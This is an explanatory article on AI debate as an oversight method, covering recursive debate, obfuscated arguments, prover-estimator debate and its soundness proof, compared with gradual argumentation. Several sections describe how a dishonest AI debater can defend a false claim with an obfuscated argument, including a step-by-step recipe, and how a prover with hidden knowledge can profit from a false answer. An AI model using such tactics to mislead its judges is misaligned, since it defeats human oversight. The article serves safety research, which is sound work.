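# Probabilities on subclaims in recursive AI debate, compared with gradual argumentation

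## Recursive debate and graded arguments

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on work that people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question in front of a human judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning side. The hope is that the judge can recognise an answer they could never have worked out themselves, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In some versions, a debater can put a probability on a point instead of calling it true or false. Gradual argumentation, a separate branch of AI research, also attaches numbers to arguments. It represents a dispute as a graph of points for and against a claim, and uses a formula to calculate how well the claim stands. Both methods use numbers on the smaller points of an argument to assess its conclusion, but in quite different ways.

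People can teach an AI some tasks by demonstration. There are other tasks that nobody can demonstrate but almost anyone can judge, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate for tasks where judging fails too, because the flaw in an answer is too subtle for a person to see or because the criticism of the answer is itself flawed. In this zero-sum game, both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner.

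"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. It follows this single line of argument and leaves out the beaches, the February weather and the case for Hawaii, which a full comparison would cover. The assumption is that Alice would have used a better objection to Bali if she had one.

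That inference depends on the debaters' skill. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, stressed in an interview with Filan (2021) that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised the relevant criticisms. A single debate early in training therefore proves little, and the result of long training on such debates matters more.

### One path down a tree

Recursive debate gives the single line of argument a fixed structure. Alice supports her answer with a few smaller claims, called subclaims, that together would establish it. Bob picks the one he thinks is false, Alice supports it with further subclaims, and they continue until they reach a question small enough for the judge to settle.

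In a toy example from *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To support that total, the debater also has to miscount in a smaller range, and claims five primes up to 10, where there are four. When challenged on that, the debater claims two primes between 5 and 10, but anybody can check that the only one is 7. Irving and colleagues also repeatedly halve the range, but start with ranges far too large to count. Thirty rounds of halving reduce the numbers up to about a billion to a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

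A debate saves work by following only one path down the tree of claims. If every claim has q subclaims (the width) and the tree has d levels (the depth), the full argument has q to the power d statements at the bottom. With ten subclaims and six levels, that is a million statements, of which a debate reaches one. In an idealised setting where a fast computer program stands in for the judge, Irving and colleagues proved that perfect play gives the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

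The arguments need not be mathematical. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2026) describes an AI system that submits a large change to a piece of software while a second system reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces through the function, the reviewer disputes what a library call does at one step, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person can check this in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

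### Obfuscated arguments

All of this depends on Bob knowing which subclaim is false. The PSPACE proof can assume he does because its debaters have unlimited computing power. Real systems have limited computing power, so Bob may be unable to find the false subclaim, as with factoring.

Suppose Alice claims that 8,633, which is 89 times 97, is prime. A composite number always has a factor between 2 and its square root, so the debaters only need to check up to 92. Alice offers three subclaims: there is no factor from 2 to 31, none from 32 to 62, and none from 63 to 92. Bob finds 89, picks the third subclaim and wins. If the number is instead hundreds of digits long, and again the product of two large primes, both debaters can still use the Miller–Rabin test to learn quickly that it is composite. But the test doesn't produce a factor, and nobody knows an efficient method that does. The debaters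 therefore know that one of the three subclaims is false, but not which one.

Bob can only guess which interval contains the factor, and each guess has a one in three chance of being right. Alice then splits the chosen interval again, so after twenty rounds the chance that Bob's interval still contains the factor is about one in three and a half billion. If it doesn't, the debate ends on a small interval with no factor in it, the judge confirms this, and Alice wins with a false answer.

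Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in their December 2020 report, *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, even though both may know it is there. They did not think factoring itself would trouble a real debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that the primality test has a short proof that anyone competent could check for errors, while Alice's case rests on a search nobody could carry out. They were worried because they had met the same pattern in ordinary language, where the bad argument did not look so different from a good one.

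The OpenAI team had encountered it in debates between people. In late 2019 the team was testing debate using debaters who knew physics well and human judges who did not. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a wrong one. The target was for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading.

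Free-form debate did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on it. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the conversation away from their weak points. Making both sides recurse on a single claim dealt with the dodging, but short claims turned out to be slippery. "The iceberg" could mean the ice with its air bubble or the ice alone, and a debater could switch between the two as convenient. The team's remedy was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater from the moment of the original statement, a copy with no knowledge of where the debate went next. (With people they had to approximate this.)

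None of these rule changes prevented obfuscation. Barnes, playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, was fairly sure that without friction the two jets must reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But Barnes could not find the error in an argument from Bernoulli's principle that one jet goes further. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct arguments like this for every physics question they had studied.

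They also gave a recipe for defending a false claim F. A debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and offers two subclaims, that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of them is false, because if A is true, it cannot imply the false F, and if A is false, the first subclaim fails. Splitting each subclaim the same way gives four statements, of which exactly one is false, and each has a one in four chance of being false. After enough rounds, each statement on its own is almost certainly true.

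The evidence for this is weaker than its influence on later work might suggest. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can do this at will. They had come up with a number of such arguments and found them convincing as examples when they looked them over. The examples show that the problem exists, but not how often a trained AI system would produce such arguments.

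### Admitting uncertainty

Obfuscated arguments are hard to prohibit because an honest argument can also be long and depend on every one of its steps. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest argument trees for their physics questions, and each had around thirty statements with less than half of the tree filled in. The two sides disagreed very little at the bottom of these trees, at most by roughly 100% against 96%. But if each of thirty necessary steps has a 96% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all thirty are right is only 29%. An honest critic of an obfuscated argument can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument.

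The best reply for an honest critic who knows that an argument has a flaw but cannot find it is to say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. That reply loses the debate if the rules require the critic to name the false step. This is the main reason to let debaters state probabilities for subclaims.

Irving and colleagues already suggested in their 2018 proposal that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it has overstated it. They noted that some arguments combine many pieces of weak evidence, and that attacking the weakest piece of such an argument would be unfair.

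Probabilities then need a suitable scoring rule. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that has a 98% chance of being true, for which the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. They used a logarithmic score instead, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Compared with the honest debater, the dishonest one then gains about 0.02 in each of the 98 cases but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, and so does worse on average.

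Better scoring did not remove the obfuscation problem. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate was reliable only for arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if there were one, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless many of its parts are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later based a protocol on the honest critic's reply. One debater, the prover, supplies the subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to give their probabilities, which the prover must then show to be wrong.

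### From subclaims to claims

Doubts about subclaims are useful only if there is a way to turn them into a doubt about the claim above. An aggregator is the agreed rule that computes the truth value of a claim from the truth values of its subclaims. The factoring argument uses AND, since the number is prime only if every interval is free of factors. Under OR, one true subclaim is enough, as when someone offers several separate proofs of one theorem. Under majority vote, more than half of the subclaims must be true, as in the claim that most published trials found a drug effective.

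An aggregator works on truth values, though, and Bob has only probabilities. The marginal probability of a subclaim is its probability taken alone. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, and so also records how they hang together. If Bob thinks the factor of the long number is equally likely to lie in any of the three intervals, each subclaim of the form "there is no factor here" has a marginal probability of two thirds. Those three marginals are compatible with very different joint distributions, and the choice between them decides what happens at the top:

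| Connection between the three subclaims | AND (all true) | OR (at least one true) | Majority (at least two true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is false | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Independent of one another | 30% | 96% | 74% |
| All true together or all false together | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Bob is in the situation of the first row. If he gave each of the three subclaims a probability of two thirds, and someone multiplied these as though the subclaims were independent, the result would be about a 30% chance that a number he knows to be composite is prime. Barnes and Christiano had the same problem with pairs of subclaims, A and B, that could not both be true. Giving 50% to each hid the honest debater's knowledge that one was false, so they had debaters answer conditionally, with 50% for A and 0% for B if A is true.

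### Arguments with strengths

Research on formal argumentation instead starts from a graph. In the framework that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, each point is an argument, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first attacks the second. The framework uses only the pattern of attacks, not the content of the arguments. Later authors added a second kind of arrow, for support, and then numbers. In these numerical versions, every argument begins with a base score, usually between 0 and 1, and a rule called a gradual semantics raises or lowers that score based on the arguments for and against it. The resulting score is the argument's strength.

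Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, give a small example about AI and employment. The central argument, that the effect on jobs remains uncertain, has a base score of 0.5. An argument that automation will inevitably cause massive job losses attacks it, with a score of 0.9. Two cautious arguments from history and from long-term studies support it, with scores of 0.1 and 0.2. The attack outweighs the support, so the central argument should end up below 0.5, but how far below depends on the rule. Three established rules put it at 0.41, 0.37 and 0.19. (Alfano and colleagues print 0.62 for a fourth, but the formula they state for it gives 0.35.)

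It is hard to say which of these figures is correct, because a strength need not represent a probability. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) allows the starting number to be read as either initial credence in an argument or the argument's importance. A probabilistic branch of the field assigns probabilities to the possible versions of the graph and works out how often an argument would be acceptable across them. That can take an exponential amount of computation. Computing strengths takes less, and needs only one pass through the graph if it has no cycles.

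Strengths and probabilities also differ in the direction of influence. Potyka (2018) points out in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* that strength moves only along the arrows, from an argument to the ones it attacks or supports, whereas influence between probabilities usually runs both ways. Bob's reasoning about the long number runs against the arrows. He learns from the primality test that the top claim is false, so he lowers his confidence in every interval beneath it. In an argument graph whose arrows run only upwards, a discovery about the conclusion does not change the strengths of its supporters.

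Comparing the methods raises two questions, which have to be answered from the definitions because no published work seems to have compared them. The first is how uncertainty passes upward, specifically what information about the connections between the parts each method keeps when it calculates a number for the whole. The second is how much error in the parts each method can tolerate before the number for the whole is badly wrong.

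## How the estimator assigns probabilities and the prover challenges them

In prover-estimator debate, the choice of subclaim moves from Bob, the estimator, to Alice, the prover. Alice earns points by showing that Bob's probabilities are wrong, and Bob loses the same number of points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the protocol in July 2026, after some of them found an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version. The revised protocol works as follows.

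### The opening

The debaters start with a question, an aggregator and a number ρ, which limits how much errors may grow from one level of the tree to the next. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the claim above them is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. The rewards in the debate depend on r = 1/ρ.

Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes, and a trusted source of randomness draws yes with that probability and no otherwise. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she receives an initial reward of r^(d+1), where d is the depth of the tree.

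Suppose Alice says yes and Bob gives yes a probability of 0.6. Alice then has a 60% chance of winning the initial reward from Bob. A lower probability, such as 0.3 or 0, would reduce his expected loss, so the opening by itself gives him a reason to disagree with Alice even when she is right. The later rounds have to penalize him for doing this.

### A round of debate

Each round starts with a claim and a probability that Bob has already given it. In the top round, these are the original question and his opening estimate. The round has six steps:

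1. Alice makes a call on Bob's probability: too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1).
2. She breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over the answers to the subclaims. With three subclaims, that means eight probabilities.
4. The random source draws one combination from Bob's distribution, and the aggregator turns it into an answer for the claim, 1 for true or 0 for false.
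5. Alice receives r^k × call × (aggregated answer − earlier probability). Here k is the level of the round, which counts down from d at the top to 1.
6. Alice picks one subclaim. The next round starts from that subclaim and its marginal probability in Bob's distribution.

Step 5 tests whether Bob is consistent. Suppose he gave a claim a probability of 0.6 and Alice says that is too low. She gains 0.4 times r^k if the drawn combination makes the claim true and loses 0.6 times r^k if it makes the claim false. If Bob's new distribution also makes the claim true 60% of the time, her gains and losses cancel out on average, but if it does so 90% of the time, she gains 0.3 times r^k on average. So Alice earns this reward, which doesn't involve the human judge, by predicting which way Bob's probability will move once he has seen her subclaims.

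Alice has to choose the direction of her challenge before she sees Bob's new distribution. Otherwise she could compare his two statements, find any small mismatch between them and always choose the direction that benefits her.

The draw in step 4 reflects any connections between the subclaims in Bob's joint distribution. But only the chosen subclaim's marginal probability passes to the next round. The debate is then about that subclaim alone, and the connections Bob gave it to the others no longer matter.

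### The human check

After the round at level 1, the debate reaches a claim small enough for a person to judge. Alice makes a last call on Bob's probability and receives call × (human verdict − Bob's probability), where the verdict is again 1 or 0.

A claim at this level concerns a small part of the implicit proof, which is Brown-Cohen and colleagues' term for the complete evidence for Alice's answer. The full proof would usually be far too long to write out. A fresh copy of Alice supplies the relevant part, and the human judges it. The copy has seen the question but not the debate, so it can't invent evidence to suit the path the debate took. The OpenAI team had used copies in a similar way to stop debaters from changing what they meant by "the iceberg".

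Alice's payoff is the sum of the initial reward, the rewards from the rounds and the result of the human check. (The formula at the end of the printed protocol leaves out the initial reward, but the proofs count it.)

If the human is systematically wrong, the payoffs will be wrong too. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes in plain language the first version, in which the rewards more than doubled each round. In the comments, Charlie Steiner imagined people who judge every negative-sounding claim improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses between them, so she can steer the debate towards such claims. Bob must then contradict either the human or his own earlier estimates, and he loses points either way. Irving agreed that this was a big issue and hoped for protocols that could withstand at least some kinds of systematic error.

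### A debate with numbers

Suppose three trials tested a drug and all of them found it effective. Alice claims that most of them did. The tree has a depth of one, with one subclaim for each trial, and the aggregator is majority vote.

To make the majority fail, Bob has to doubt at least two of the three trials at once. He needs the least doubt about each trial if exactly two are negative whenever the vote fails, with each pair equally likely. If the vote fails 40% of the time, each trial is then negative two thirds as often, or about 27% of the time. An error of 27% in each trial therefore becomes an error of 40% in the vote, which is 1.5 times as much. No other arrangement amplifies the error more, so ρ is 1.5 and r is two thirds. The weights are r², or 0.44, for the initial reward, 0.67 for the consistency reward, and 1 for the human check.

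In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, Alice's honest strategy is to call "too low" on every true claim and "too high" on every false one, then pick the subclaim where Bob's probability is furthest from the truth. She therefore needs to know the right answer to every subclaim she might have to defend.

An honest Bob assigns probability 1 to the top claim and to each trial. Alice gets the initial reward of 0.44 and nothing afterwards, since there is no error for her to point out.

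Now suppose Bob says 0.6 at the top. This cuts Alice's initial reward to 0.6 × 0.44, or about 0.27 on average. She calls his estimate too low and presents the three trials. Bob can stay consistent with a majority that holds 60% of the time by giving each trial a probability of about 0.73, which is as high as he can go if he treats them equally. Alice then earns nothing in this round. In the next, she picks any trial and says its probability is too low. The human confirms that the trial was positive, and she gains the missing 0.27. Her total is 0.53, so Bob has done worse than if he had been honest.

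He has other ways to continue after saying 0.6, but none of them leaves Alice with less:

| What Bob does | His probability for each trial | Initial reward | Consistency reward | Human check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest throughout | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Says 0.6, then tells the truth about the trials | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Says 0.6, and has exactly two trials negative whenever the vote fails | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
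| Says 0.6, and has the trials all positive or all negative together | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Says 0.6, and treats the trials as independent | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

The last three rows have the same top-level probability and differ only in how Bob correlates the trials. He loses 0.43 in the human check if he treats them as independent, and 0.27 if he chooses the correlation that suits him best. The definition of ρ has to allow for the worst correlation because Bob is free to choose. He would lose even more by flatly denying the claim. If he says 0 at the top and then spreads his doubt in the way that minimizes his loss, each trial gets one third, and Alice receives 0.67 from the human check.

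These totals are averages over the random draws, and the result of a single debate can be quite different. When Bob says 0.6 and then 0.73 for each trial, Alice can end up with anything from −0.13 to 0.98.

### Why the rewards grow

In the same example, suppose that every stage had a weight of 1. An honest Bob would lose 1 to Alice. If he instead said 0.6 and then 0.73, he would lose 0.6 at the start, nothing for consistency and 0.27 at the end, for a total of 0.87. Lying would benefit him because he would save 0.4 by doubting the top claim and lose only 0.27 when the human caught him.

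Bob can use this trick at every level, because several slightly doubtful subclaims can add up to a very doubtful claim. In a ρ-stable argument, though, his largest doubt can shrink by at most a factor of ρ from one level to the next. The rewards grow by a factor of 1/r = ρ per level, so the smaller doubt reduces his reward by as much at the lower level as the larger one did above it. The initial reward has the smallest weight, so Bob always gains less by doubting a true answer at the top than he loses later, either to the human or in whichever round he returns to the truth.

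This arrangement makes the honest prover's reward small in deep trees. Against an honest estimator, she receives only the initial reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 1.5 and ten levels, that is about 0.012, while a single human check can be worth up to 1.

### Bob doesn't have to find the flaw

The obfuscated argument about the long number goes differently under these rules. Bob knows the number is composite, so he gives Alice's claim that it is prime a probability of 0, and she gets no initial reward. When she presents her three intervals, he answers with a joint distribution in which exactly one of the three subclaims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every combination the random source can draw makes Alice's claim false, which is consistent with his probability of 0, so she gets no reward for inconsistency either.

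Alice picks an interval that Bob has given a two-thirds probability of containing the factor, but she knows no more than he does about where it is. If a human could check the interval at this point and she called Bob's estimate too low, she would gain one third in two cases out of three and lose two thirds in the other, for an average gain of zero.

If Alice keeps splitting for twenty rounds, Bob can keep dividing his doubt equally. By the end, his probability that her last interval contains no factor is only about one part in 3.5 billion short of certainty. When the human confirms that it contains none, Alice earns about one 3.5-billionth of a point, whereas under the old rules she would have won the debate. Bob has said only that there is a flaw somewhere and that he doesn't know where.

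Alice must say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The truth about an interval is either 0 or 1, so an estimate of two thirds is always off by at least a third. If Alice were rewarded for the size of the error alone, she would score 0.44 on average against that reasonable estimate without knowing anything about factors. She can only name the direction of the error better than chance if she knows something that Bob's estimate doesn't reflect.

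If Alice does know more, the rules can reward her for a false claim. Suppose she has secretly multiplied the two primes herself. She claims that the number is prime, picks the interval that contains the factor and calls Bob's estimate of two thirds too high. If a human can check the interval, the verdict refutes her argument but earns her two thirds of a point. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about cases like this, where Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the debaters are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, with access to the same heuristics. He thought that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things if Bob could also see her context or her reasoning. He expected the protocol to fail if the prover were much stronger.

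Barnes praised the formal work in the same discussion but did not think it solved the examples from 2020. Ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated had always been a safe option. In Barnes's view, the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones, and Bob can spread small doubts over a long honest argument too.

### Earlier ways to state or bet on probabilities

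In the first rules for recursive debate, debaters had to weigh their chances of winning without stating them. Barnes and colleagues let each debater raise objections to the other's argument, which the other could concede or challenge. One of the challenged objections became the subject of the next round, and the winner of that round won the debate. A debater therefore benefited from challenging an objection only if they were more likely to win a round about it than to win after conceding it. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning had a reason to raise any objection that would succeed more than 10% of the time.

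The team was unsure what a judge should conclude when nobody challenged anything. The answer depended on how the debaters chose what to challenge, and they would base that choice on what they expected the judge to conclude.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had debaters state probabilities and also say whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. If only one was willing, that debater chose. If both were, one was picked at random, and if neither was, the debate ended. Under the earlier rule, a debater picked at random chose the branch, and a dishonest debater could use every turn to return to the same question, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could settle.

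A debater who spends effort on a branch is betting that it contains an error worth finding. This bet doesn't help an honest debater against an obfuscated argument, because every branch looks equally unpromising.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the probabilities come from the prover rather than an estimator. The prover writes out an entire argument, step by step, in a form that people could check. Some steps depend on human judgement, and people don't always agree, so for each of these steps the prover states the probability that a person would say yes.

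Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. The prover leaves out one study and assigns a probability of 75% that a human would see such a flaw in it. If the opponent disputes this, human raters look at the study. The prover wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise the opponent wins.

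When the opponent doesn't object, the step needs a definite answer before the argument can continue. Each debater supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine the answer, so neither debater can control it alone. In this case, the answer is yes with a probability of three in four. Later steps build on that answer, and if the opponent never objects, the last answer settles the debate.

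This method also needs a limit on how errors grow, because tiny errors across thousands of steps could add up to a completely different conclusion. The 2023 theorem therefore assumes a number K such that, if the probabilities of human answers all change by no more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits prover-estimator debate with introducing stability. The definition was new, but K had already served a similar purpose. K applies to the whole argument at once, while ρ applies to each level separately.

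The number of human answers the judge needs depends on K and not on the length of the argument. Even with a K of 1, the constants in the printed protocol require roughly 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. (The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.) The theorem describes how the number of answers grows, but the procedure is impractical with the printed constants.

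Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments because the prover has to spell out every step and the opponent can check them all. But this loses the efficiency of following a single path.

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) sketched a protocol without probabilities to try to get those savings back. A debater can answer a question with yes, no or "I don't know", and Bob tries to show that Alice is only pretending to know.

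With the long number, Bob can do this by multiplying two large primes of his own and asking a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some interval. She can't work it out, but Bob knows the answer, so he can prove her wrong if she confidently gives the wrong one. Such a planted question is called a trapdoor. If Bob can show that Alice is confidently wrong about his number, she probably doesn't know the answers for the original number either.

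For this to work in general, Bob must be able to produce questions of the same kind as Alice's together with their answers. That isn't always possible. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. If the task is to find an input that gives one particular output, Bob can't plant a question with a known solution without first solving the task himself. If the output can vary from question to question, he can choose an input, run the function and set the result as the target.

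Alice must also be unable to tell Bob's questions from the real ones. Otherwise she can admit that she doesn't know the answers to his and still claim to know the others. A reader pointed out that she could just say "I don't know". According to the reply, Bob would need some way to show that the planted questions were about as hard as the original ones, so that her repeated admissions counted as evidence against her. Brown-Cohen and Irving didn't know how to turn this into a precise and useful assumption, so they couldn't complete the protocol. They already had another protocol with better properties, according to the same reply, and a year later they published prover-estimator debate.

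## Why a dishonest prover gains little

Bob could deal with the obfuscated argument about the long number by spreading his doubt evenly over the intervals. The same approach works whenever one of q subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 1/q probability of being false, and Alice gains nothing on average by challenging him.

This is easy for Bob because Alice knows nothing about where the flaw is. But she might have a hunch that is right 40% of the time, or recognise some kinds of subclaim and not others. Soundness is the guarantee that Bob can hold any dishonest prover to a low payoff, whatever partial knowledge she has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this by showing that Bob always has a set of estimates that Alice can't tell apart from the truth.

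### Estimates that pass for the truth

The idea comes from research on prediction algorithms. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked what it can mean to give a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years, when the patient will either survive or not and nobody can repeat the experiment. They proposed comparing records of patients' real outcomes with records whose outcomes are drawn at random using the predicted probabilities. The predictions are outcome-indistinguishable if no test in an agreed family can tell the two sets of records apart.

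In a debate, a record consists of a situation and an outcome. The situation is the original question, the claim under discussion, Bob's earlier probability for it and Alice's subclaims. The outcome is a combination of true and false subclaims. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if every test f satisfies

|E[f(x, t, b)] − E[f(x, z, b)]| < δ.

Here x is the situation, b is Bob's distribution in that situation, t is the true combination, and z is a combination drawn from b. E is the average over situations and random draws. Each test is a small computation that can consult Alice and returns a number between −1 and 1. The largest difference Bob can tolerate is δ.

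Estimates can meet this condition without being accurate. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which half the people are certain to have some outcome and half are certain not to, but no efficient method can tell who is who. A prediction of 50% for everybody is then wrong by 50 percentage points in every case, and no efficient test can expose it. They note that this is also a drawback, because one can learn an incorrect model and never find out by efficient inspection.

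Ordinary calibration is too weak for Bob's purposes. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims they give a probability of 70% are true. If half of all claims are true, Bob is calibrated when he says 50% every time. But if Alice can recognise the true ones, she will call his estimate too low on those and too high on the others, and gain 0.5 every time. The tests rule out such estimates. In one test, Alice says whether a claim is true, and her answer is compared with the outcome. Real outcomes always match her answer, but outcomes drawn from Bob's estimates match it only half the time.

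So Bob has to be calibrated within every group of claims that Alice can pick out, a stricter property called multicalibration. For yes-or-no outcomes, Dwork and colleagues proved that multicalibration is essentially equivalent to indistinguishability when the tests can see the predictions, as they can here.

### Why Alice's rewards stay small

Alice's reward in a round depends on her call, Bob's earlier probability and the answer the aggregator produces from the random draw. Anyone who can consult Alice can compute the reward from the situation, Bob's distribution and the drawn combination. The reward is therefore one of the tests, so its average would change by less than δ if the random source used the true answers instead of drawing from Bob's distribution.

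Given the true answers to the subclaims, the aggregator gives the true answer to the claim. Alice's reward then equals the error in Bob's earlier probability, counted as positive if she named the right direction. That probability came from the previous round, where Bob's estimates were also indistinguishable from the truth. Naming the direction of his error is another test for distinguishing them, so her average gain from it is also below δ. Her average reward in each round is therefore below 2δ.

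The human check adds at most δ, and so does the opening, beyond what Alice earns there for right answers. In a tree with d levels, this comes to (2d + 2)δ. Bob needs a δ of roughly η/2d to keep the total below some small number η. Averaged over questions, Alice's payoff is then less than

P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

An Alice who always gives the wrong answer to the top question gets less than η. One who is right 80% of the time gets at most 80% of the honest prover's reward, plus η. With ρ = 1.5 and ten levels, the honest prover's reward is about 0.012, so if η were 0.01, an Alice who always lies could earn almost as much as one who is always honest. Bob would need an η closer to 0.001.

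### Constructing the estimates

The remaining task is to show that Bob can always find such estimates without being far more powerful than Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct them as follows:

1. In every situation, give all combinations of answers the same probability. With three subclaims, each of the eight combinations gets 1/8.
2. Look for a test that separates the current estimates from the truth by at least δ. If there is none, stop.
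3. If the test scores higher on the truth, add a small multiple of its score to the probability of each combination. If it scores lower on the truth, subtract.
4. The new numbers may be negative or may not add up to 1. Replace them with the nearest proper probability distribution and return to step 2.

Suppose, in the simplest case of one claim at a time, that Alice recognises a fifth of all claims as true and knows nothing about the others, half of which are true. Bob initially gives every claim a 50% probability. A useful test scores 1 if Alice recognises the claim and the outcome is "true", and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.20 on the real outcomes and 0.10 on outcomes drawn from Bob's estimates. If δ is 0.05, the gap of 0.10 is too large.

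A step of 0.3 raises "true" from 0.5 to 0.8 for the recognised claims and leaves "false" at 0.5. The nearest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.65 and 0.35. The gap is 0.07, which is still too large. One more step gives 0.8 and 0.2, with a gap of 0.04, and the process stops. Bob still says 80% about claims that Alice knows to be true and 50% about all the others, but she gains only 0.04 on average by calling his estimates too low on the claims she recognises.

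The process has to stop because every step can bring the estimates closer to the truth. Measure the distance as the sum of squared differences between Bob's probabilities and the true ones, averaged over situations. It starts below 1. Suppose a test finds a gap of at least δ, and Bob takes a step of δ/2^q. Moving towards the truth reduces the squared distance by at least 2δ²/2^q, and overshooting adds back at most δ²/2^q. The replacement in step 4 can't increase the distance, because the truth is itself a proper distribution. The distance therefore falls by at least δ²/2^q each time, and since it can't fall below zero, there are at most 2^q/δ² steps. With three subclaims and a δ of 0.01, that is 80,000. (The published proof uses steps that shrink over time and a standard theorem about online gradient descent, but the limit grows in the same way.)

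This limit doesn't depend on how hard the truth is to compute. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) builds on a similar general result, that any function, however hard, has a simple stand-in that a given class of tests can't distinguish from it. Bob can't factor the long number, but he can give probabilities good enough to deal with an Alice who can't factor it either.

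Nobody can run this construction, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, because steps 2 and 3 compare Bob's estimates with the true answers, which may take an exponential amount of work to compute. The finished strategy, however, needs only the list of tests that the construction used and the direction of each adjustment. Bob can start from equal probabilities and repeat the adjustments for the situation he faces, consulting Alice whenever a test requires it.

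The proof therefore shows that a fairly small circuit for Bob exists, but gives no method for finding it. Training would have to find it using only the payoffs from debates. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute asked whether Barnes doubted the protocol because the mere existence of small circuits was too weak a result to matter in practice. Barnes's doubts were about honest arguments, so it remained open whether existence is enough in practice.

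### How large Bob's circuit has to be

In the revised theorem, Bob's circuit has size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²),

where n is the length of the question and each gate may consult Alice. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. There are up to 2^q/δ² adjustments, and each one applies to all 2^q combinations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count another factor of 2^q for writing out the whole distribution, which the 2025 bound did not include. The tests themselves contribute q and n, and the requirement that δ be about η/2d contributes d²/η².

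The factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three subclaims and about 1.07 billion for ten, so the proof is only useful for claims with a small, fixed number of subclaims.

The size of η also matters. For the majority vote of three with ρ = 1.5, extended to ten levels and with η set at a tenth of the honest prover's reward, the formula gives about 115 billion times n, leaving out the constant. The complete tree has only 59,049 statements at the bottom, so checking them all would take far less work. The comparison improves in deeper trees, because the number of statements triples with each level while 1/η² grows by a factor of ρ², or 2.25. In general, the bound grows more slowly than the tree only if ρ² is less than q. The bound is an upper limit, though, and a trained estimator might need much less.

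The amount of computation depends partly on the algorithm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of combinations. But it also grows with the logarithm of the number of possible debaters, which for a neural network is about as large as its number of weights. To avoid this, they accepted computation that grows faster with q.

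Bob only needs to withstand tests that take his distribution and the outcome as input. Hu and Vadhan showed that the computation this requires grows only polynomially with the number of possible outcomes. They also proved that full multicalibration, which Bob doesn't need, requires circuits whose size is exponential in the number of outcomes, which is 1,024 for ten subclaims.

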